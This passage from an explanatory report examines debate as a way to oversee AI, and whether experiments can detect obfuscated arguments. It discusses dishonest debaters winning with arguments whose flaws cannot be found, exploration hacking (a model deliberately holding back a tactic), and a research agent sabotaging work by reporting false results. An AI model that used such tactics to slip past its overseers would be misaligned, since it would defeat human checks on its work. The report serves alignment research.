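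This supports Pfau, because it shows that the new protocols reject fragile arguments for a good reason and not because they are badly designed. It also supports Barnes, because no change to the rules will bring the honest arguments she worried about within reach if human verdicts remain a black box and the debaters have no other way to find a flaw. It does not rule out her hope of using the debaters' understanding, because the proof assumes that Bob can find out whether a final statement is true only by asking for a verdict on it. A mathematician often notices at once that something is wrong with a false lemma, and a Bob with that kind of knowledge could go straight to the faulty branch. Li and colleagues also wonder whether a protocol could exploit Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, but they do not have such a protocol.

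### An attempt to train the protocol

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they call the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate with language models. They took questions from QuALITY, the dataset of long passages also used in the hidden-story debates. Each debate began with the claim that a particular option was the right answer.

Both players started as copies of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and the estimator had the passage in its prompt. In place of a human judge, Guan and Hou had two larger commercial models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, check the final claim several times, and took a majority vote. They repeated the training with Llama models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Training the largest for 120 rounds took four days.

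The models learned very little. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no upward trend. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the truth, kept fluctuating, although training aimed directly at lowering it. The prover's average reward was mostly negative with the smallest model and close to zero with the larger ones. Guan and Hou also tracked how far the smallest prover had moved from the original model, which stayed almost flat. They conclude that a prover that never learned would probably have behaved about the same.

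A transcript from the 3-billion-parameter run shows that the debates differed greatly from those in the theory. The prover's first subclaim did not represent the main claim, and the next had no direct connection to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level.

The rewards also differed from those in the paper. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator loses whatever the prover gains and is not told whether the intermediate subclaims are true. Guan and Hou instead trained the estimator on the commercial models' verdicts about the subclaims. They rewarded the prover for finding subclaims on which the estimator was wrong and for arguments that led to the correct final answer. Their account of the rewards includes no consistency check between rounds. A judge who can label every subclaim and the final answer hardly needs a debate, so this setup does not test whether the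 protocol can work without such a judge.

The training was also short. It updated the estimator every round but the prover only every fifth, so the prover received about 20 updates in 100 rounds. A penalty discouraged the prover from drifting from the original model. The abstract mentions agents that learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but that is hard to reconcile with a prover that barely changed.

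Guan and Hou say that their results do not refute the protocol. They call the failures structural rather than effects of scale or implementation, and blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way language models learn. But they also list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes, and their experiment cannot separate these explanations. The 3-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models failed too, but these are still small, and a model that cannot split a claim into relevant parts will fail under almost any system of rewards.

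The experiment provides almost no evidence about obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou kept the argument trees shallow to save computation, and acknowledge that this excluded the deep trees in which obfuscation arises. They did not build any arguments with hidden flaws or measure whether the prover produced them. The passages were also short enough for either player to search. The poor results do not contradict the theorems, because these provers did not reliably offer stable arguments or know the answers to their subclaims, and the theorems do not guarantee that training will find a good strategy for the estimator.

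Theoretical work has begun to address that last gap. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) observe that earlier theory mostly analyzed the game between two debaters before a known judge and ignored debate's role as a training method. They treat debate as online learning, in which a learner answers a series of questions and improves from the feedback on each. They find that adversarial debate is sometimes not the best way to learn from a judge, so they also define a cooperative version. Their result gives a reason to doubt that a protocol with the right equilibrium will automatically be a good way to train, though it does not explain what went wrong with the Llama models.

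Guan and Hou suggest fixing the parts in order. Researchers would first make sure the final verdicts are reliable, then collect coherent subclaims, then train the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and only then train both players together. A test with deep trees and hidden flaws would come last. Nobody appears to have published such a test, or a second attempt to train the protocol, since their paper came out in June 2026.

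## Whether good experimental results count against the objection

Since the physics debates of 2020, nobody appears to have published an experiment in which an argument had a flaw that neither debater could find. But judges have done well in many debates of other kinds, which might be indirect evidence against the objection. If dishonest debaters can often build obfuscated arguments, judges should have decided some of those debates wrongly because of them. The strength of this evidence depends on how different the results would have been if the objection were right.

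### How far a good result should change one's mind

Probability theory has a rule for this:

odds on the objection after a result = odds before × P(result if the objection is right) / P(result if it is wrong)

A result that is equally likely in both cases leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive it is.

Experiments on ordinary questions cannot refute one part of the objection, which is that honesty can be intractably harder than deception in some debate games. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, stated this claim in its 2025 alignment research agenda. A high average score on other questions is compatible with it. But Barnes and Christiano also claimed that a dishonest debater can often exploit the difficulty. If they are right about how often, and debaters use the tactic when they can, average accuracy should suffer.

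Obfuscated arguments may lower the judge's average accuracy only slightly. Suppose 5% of questions allow a winning obfuscated argument. Average accuracy then falls by at most 5 percentage points, and it falls that far only if the judge would otherwise have been right on all of those questions and is now wrong on all of them. If the judge cannot tell the two sides apart and guesses, accuracy on those questions might fall from 85% to 50%, which lowers the overall average by 1.75 points.

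Now suppose that researchers run 200 debates in which the tactic is available and 200 in which it is not, with accuracy near 85%. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it varies by chance, is

√(0.85 × 0.15/200 + 0.85 × 0.15/200) ≈ 0.036

or about 3.6 points. By the usual 5% standard, a difference has to reach about 7 points to be statistically significant. A true fall of 5 points would produce a significant result only about a quarter of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the researchers would need about 900 debates of each kind.

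The table shows how the required number changes with the share of questions that allow the tactic, assuming the judge guesses on those questions and is right 85% of the time on the rest.

| Questions that allow the tactic | Fall in average accuracy | Debates of each kind for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.75 points | about 6,800 |
| 20% | 7 points | about 480 |
| 50% | 17.5 points | about 90 |
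| 100% | 35 points | about 25 |

The published experiments compare debate with consultancy or with a judge working alone, not with debate free of obfuscated arguments. Obfuscated arguments would therefore only shrink debate's advantage, and nobody knows how large that advantage would have been without them. A judge who scores 85% may be unaffected by the tactic, or might have scored 90% without it.

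Suppose consultancy gives 70% accuracy, and debate gives 85% if the objection is wrong and 80% if it is right. With 200 judgments in each format, debate would show a significant advantage about 95% of the time if the objection is wrong, and about 64% of the time if it is right. Someone who thought the objection had a 50% chance of being right should lower that to about 40% after seeing a significant advantage.

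That calculation assumes that the debaters use obfuscated arguments whenever doing so would work. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that they do, the same result lowers the 50% to about 49%. One in ten may even be too high for debaters who were only following a prompt. Trained debaters had more reason to find the tactic, but they also had easier ways to win.

A capable model might also deliberately avoid a winning tactic so that training does not reinforce it, which researchers call exploration hacking. One proposed check is to stop training Alice, continue training Bob against her, and see whether her reward falls. If her reward stays high, that is some evidence that she was not holding back. But it would also stay high if she won with obfuscated arguments, because their flaws might be too hard for Bob to find even with extra training.

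### Reasons to think the results do count

The results are stronger evidence against a bolder version of the objection, that obfuscated arguments decide a large share of the debates people actually run. If such arguments had left judges guessing on half of the questions, accuracy could not have exceeded 75%, but human judges in the hidden-story debates reached 84% and 88%. Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying, so it matters that these arguments did not dominate debates on another subject.

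Barnes herself gives reason to think the problem might rarely arise. In her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she conceded that her recipe may not work for arbitrary claims "given some relatively weak assumptions about the structure of the debaters' knowledge." People who understand a subject may seldom know as little about a relevant claim as the recipe requires.

Even partial knowledge would help the honest debater a lot. In an argument with 20 two-way splits and a single flaw, an honest debater who guesses at every split reaches the flaw about once in a million debates. One who picks the right half 70% of the time reaches it about once in 1,250 debates, and one who is right 90% of the time reaches it in 12% of debates. In training, a 12% chance of exposure could be enough to discourage lying. These figures assume the honest debater is equally well informed at every split, but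 a skilled liar would look for splits where the honest debater knows least.

Another possibility is that honest debaters can usually support what they know with a compact, stable argument. Good results bear on this more directly, because whenever an honest debater convinces a judge with a quotation or a failed test case, a compact argument existed for that question. The experiments therefore support this possibility for questions about short stories and programming problems, and to some extent for contest mathematics, but not for subjects that nobody has tried.

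The original evidence can also be challenged. If Barnes's honest debaters used the wrong tactics, as she thinks possible, the physics debates partly measured how skilled a few people were at an unfamiliar form of debate. Someone who is less confident in the objection for this reason needs less evidence to set it aside.

Pfau considers the question as someone who has to train a model. He thinks experience with current models already gives strong reason to expect them to generalize usably from subjects with checkable answers to looser questions, such as which experiment to run next. In his view, the practical question is how much it takes to make that generalization more reliable by training with debate. On this view, an average improvement would be valuable even if debate failed on some questions, and the training experiments measure the right thing.

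Pfau's argument gives developers a reason to use debate, but it does not show that obfuscated arguments are rare or harmless. On a question where debate cannot verify the answer, developers would be relying on the model to answer as well as it does on other questions, and its average accuracy on checkable tasks does not establish whether it will.

### Why the experiments could have missed the problem

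Irving does not treat the later results as an answer to the objection. In the same discussion, he wrote that experiments on scalable oversight since the original paper had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem," and that this leaves too little empirical work that gets into the details. He did not list the ways, but running too few debates is only one of them. A thousand times as many debates over short stories would still contain very few arguments too large for the debaters to search.

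The choice of questions also creates a bias. Experimenters need to know the right answer to score a debate, so they favor questions that someone can settle easily by reading a story, running a program or looking up a final number. Those are also the questions most likely to have compact arguments. UK AISI's agenda warns that tasks people can easily oversee may be unusually well suited to alignment methods, and may therefore systematically hide how those methods fail.

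This selection leaves out cases like Barnes's example of unsupervised translation. An experimenter could score a translation by asking a bilingual speaker, so a debate about it would have a known answer but possibly no compact honest argument. The story and programming experiments lack this combination. Barnes allows that such cases may be relatively rare, but an experiment that excludes them cannot show that they are rare.

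She also wants experimenters to use well-trained, well-informed human judges who engage deeply with each debate, and to aim for a standard such as getting the right answer with very high reliability. Researchers who instead try to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin need many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving agreed, and said he had recently told Pfau that this high standard distinguished Barnes's experiments from some later ones.

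A high standard also makes rare failures easier to see. Suppose a debate format fails only when a dishonest debater uses an obfuscated argument, and this happens in 5% of debates. A run of 59 debates then has a 95% chance of containing at least one failure, which researchers can study in detail. If the failure rate is 1%, they need 299 debates for the same chance. When judges are also wrong 15% of the time for other reasons, researchers can't tell these failures from ordinary mistakes unless they work out what caused each wrong verdict.

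The number of failures is not very informative unless the format is almost perfect, and debates with human judges have not come close to that. Researchers can still examine the failures one by one. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues did this and traced most of the failures to missing evidence. Their findings are a better guide to those debates than the average scores are. A small team first identified obfuscated arguments in a similar way, by examining why particular debates had failed.

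### What a developer would have to show

The difference between average accuracy and protection against obfuscated arguments is easier to see when someone has to argue that a particular system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Marie Buhl and three co-authors, outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. The system here is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results.

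The agent works in a datacenter with no outside connection. In one run of about 12 hours, it does work that would take people one to two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacenter. They would have to defend four claims:

- Training has taught the debaters to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
- Debaters who play that well give wrong answers on only a small share of questions.
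- That share does not grow too much while the company is using the agent.
- The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

Obfuscated arguments threaten the claim about wrong answers. To support that claim, Buhl and colleagues imagine a computation called M, which produces every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge check every path. M would take far too much computation to run. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true. An obfuscated argument makes debate's answer differ from M's, because M would check every step and expose the flaw, while debaters who follow a single path would probably miss it.

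Buhl and colleagues ask for a mathematical proof that debate matches M, whichever debate protocol the developer uses. Their outline has a place for evidence that small errors would not change M's answers, which is the stability assumption, but they leave it blank because they do not yet know how to support that assumption. They use trial debates elsewhere, as evidence that human judges are accurate enough. This fairly describes what most published experiments can contribute. The judges in those experiments read the whole debate, so the scores measure how well people and models judge an argument they can see in full, and give little evidence about whether one path can stand in for a huge argument that nobody reads.

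The safety case also treats errors differently from an experiment that reports an average. Nobody can tell in advance where the judge will fail, so Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error has the worst possible result. If the agent takes 1,000 actions, a harmful error rate of 1% means ten harmful actions on average, and a rate of 6% means 60. If sabotage requires 30 such actions, the difference between those rates decides whether the system is safe, yet an experiment with 200 debates of each kind would usually miss a difference of 5 percentage points.

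Where the errors fall matters as much as how many there are. Under the proposed safeguards, a version of the model debates the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if every debate finds it true. Suppose each debate wrongly approves a false paper 5% of the time:

- If the errors are independent, a false paper passes five debates about once in 3.2 million attempts.
- If 5% of false papers rest on obfuscated arguments that succeed every time, 5% of false papers pass, no matter how many debates the company runs.
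- If the agent can choose to write only papers of that kind, all of its false papers pass.

An experiment with one debate on each of a random set of false papers would find 95% accuracy in all three cases. UK AISI's agenda also distinguishes the random failures assumed in standard learning theory from the worst case for safety, in which an advanced model controls where failures occur.

A developer might accept a protocol that gives no answer when the argument is unstable. Buhl and colleagues point out that this would be safe, but not very useful if it happened on a large share of the questions that matter. They also worry that some truths have no convincing step-by-step argument, which they find especially plausible in AI research, where taste and plans may be hard to defend that way. The tasks they have in mind would take a person 5 to 15 days, whereas a debater can read one of the experimental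 stories in under half an hour. They conclude that the argument in their sketch is not strong with current techniques, and they list as an open question whether obfuscated arguments emerge as predicted.

### Direct tests that researchers have proposed

Pfau's questions about which proof a textbook uses would test whether a debater can win with a sense of what is natural in mathematics when there is nothing decisive to show the judge. This is only part of the problem, because the honest debater knows exactly which claim is false and so doesn't face a hidden flaw. The rules would have to stop debaters from quoting the book, since a quotation would be decisive.

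UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of a call for research proposals, comes closest to a direct test. It asks for a dataset of debate questions on which a dishonest system could successfully use obfuscated arguments. Such a dataset would serve as a positive control, a sample known to contain what researchers are looking for, which they use to check that their method can detect it. If the tactic is available on every question, about 25 debates with it and 25 without would usually be enough to detect the harm, as in the last row of the table above. Researchers could then try other protocols on the same questions.

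Building the dataset would be hard because its builders would have to know the right answer and have good evidence that an able opponent could not find the flaw in an argument for a wrong one. Physics questions are one option, since an experiment can settle what the water does even if nobody can say which step of an explanation is wrong. A first step would be to give the arguments from 2020 to physicists who have not seen them and measure how long they take to find the errors. The dataset would also need true answers supported by long, fragile arguments. Otherwise, a judge could get a perfect score by rejecting anything complicated.

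The same call includes a request for a benchmark of research advice whose scores do not simply rise as models improve on checkable tasks. Such a benchmark would help test Pfau's expectation. If models became much better at mathematics and programming but gave no better research advice, there would be less reason to trust generalization where debate cannot verify an answer.

UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, another part of the call, proposes studies with people, including small trials to improve the design of debate experiments and a new test of cross-examination, which Michael and colleagues did not use. It also asks researchers to run prover-estimator debate with human participants, which it says "has not been empirically tested." Finally, it proposes making small changes to what people enter into a protocol and measuring how much the result changes. If small changes rarely altered the result,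 that would be some evidence that ordinary arguments are stable.

Researchers could also train a model to misbehave instead of waiting for it to learn to. In one approach from UK AISI's agenda, a red team gives a model misaligned goals. Other researchers, who don't know how the red team did it, then apply an alignment method and measure how much of the bad behavior remains. For debate, the red team could train a model to write obfuscated arguments, since the existing experiments have lacked a debater able to do so.

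Guan and Hou tried to train prover-estimator debate in 2026, which partly answers the call to try the protocol, but they used language models instead of people and included no hidden flaws. Nobody appears to have published a dataset of obfuscated arguments by October 2026, and it is less clear whether any of the proposed human studies are under way. Li and colleagues summarized the experimental evidence for debate that month, citing experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023), Khan and colleagues (2024), and Kenton and colleagues (2024), none of which was designed to test the objection.
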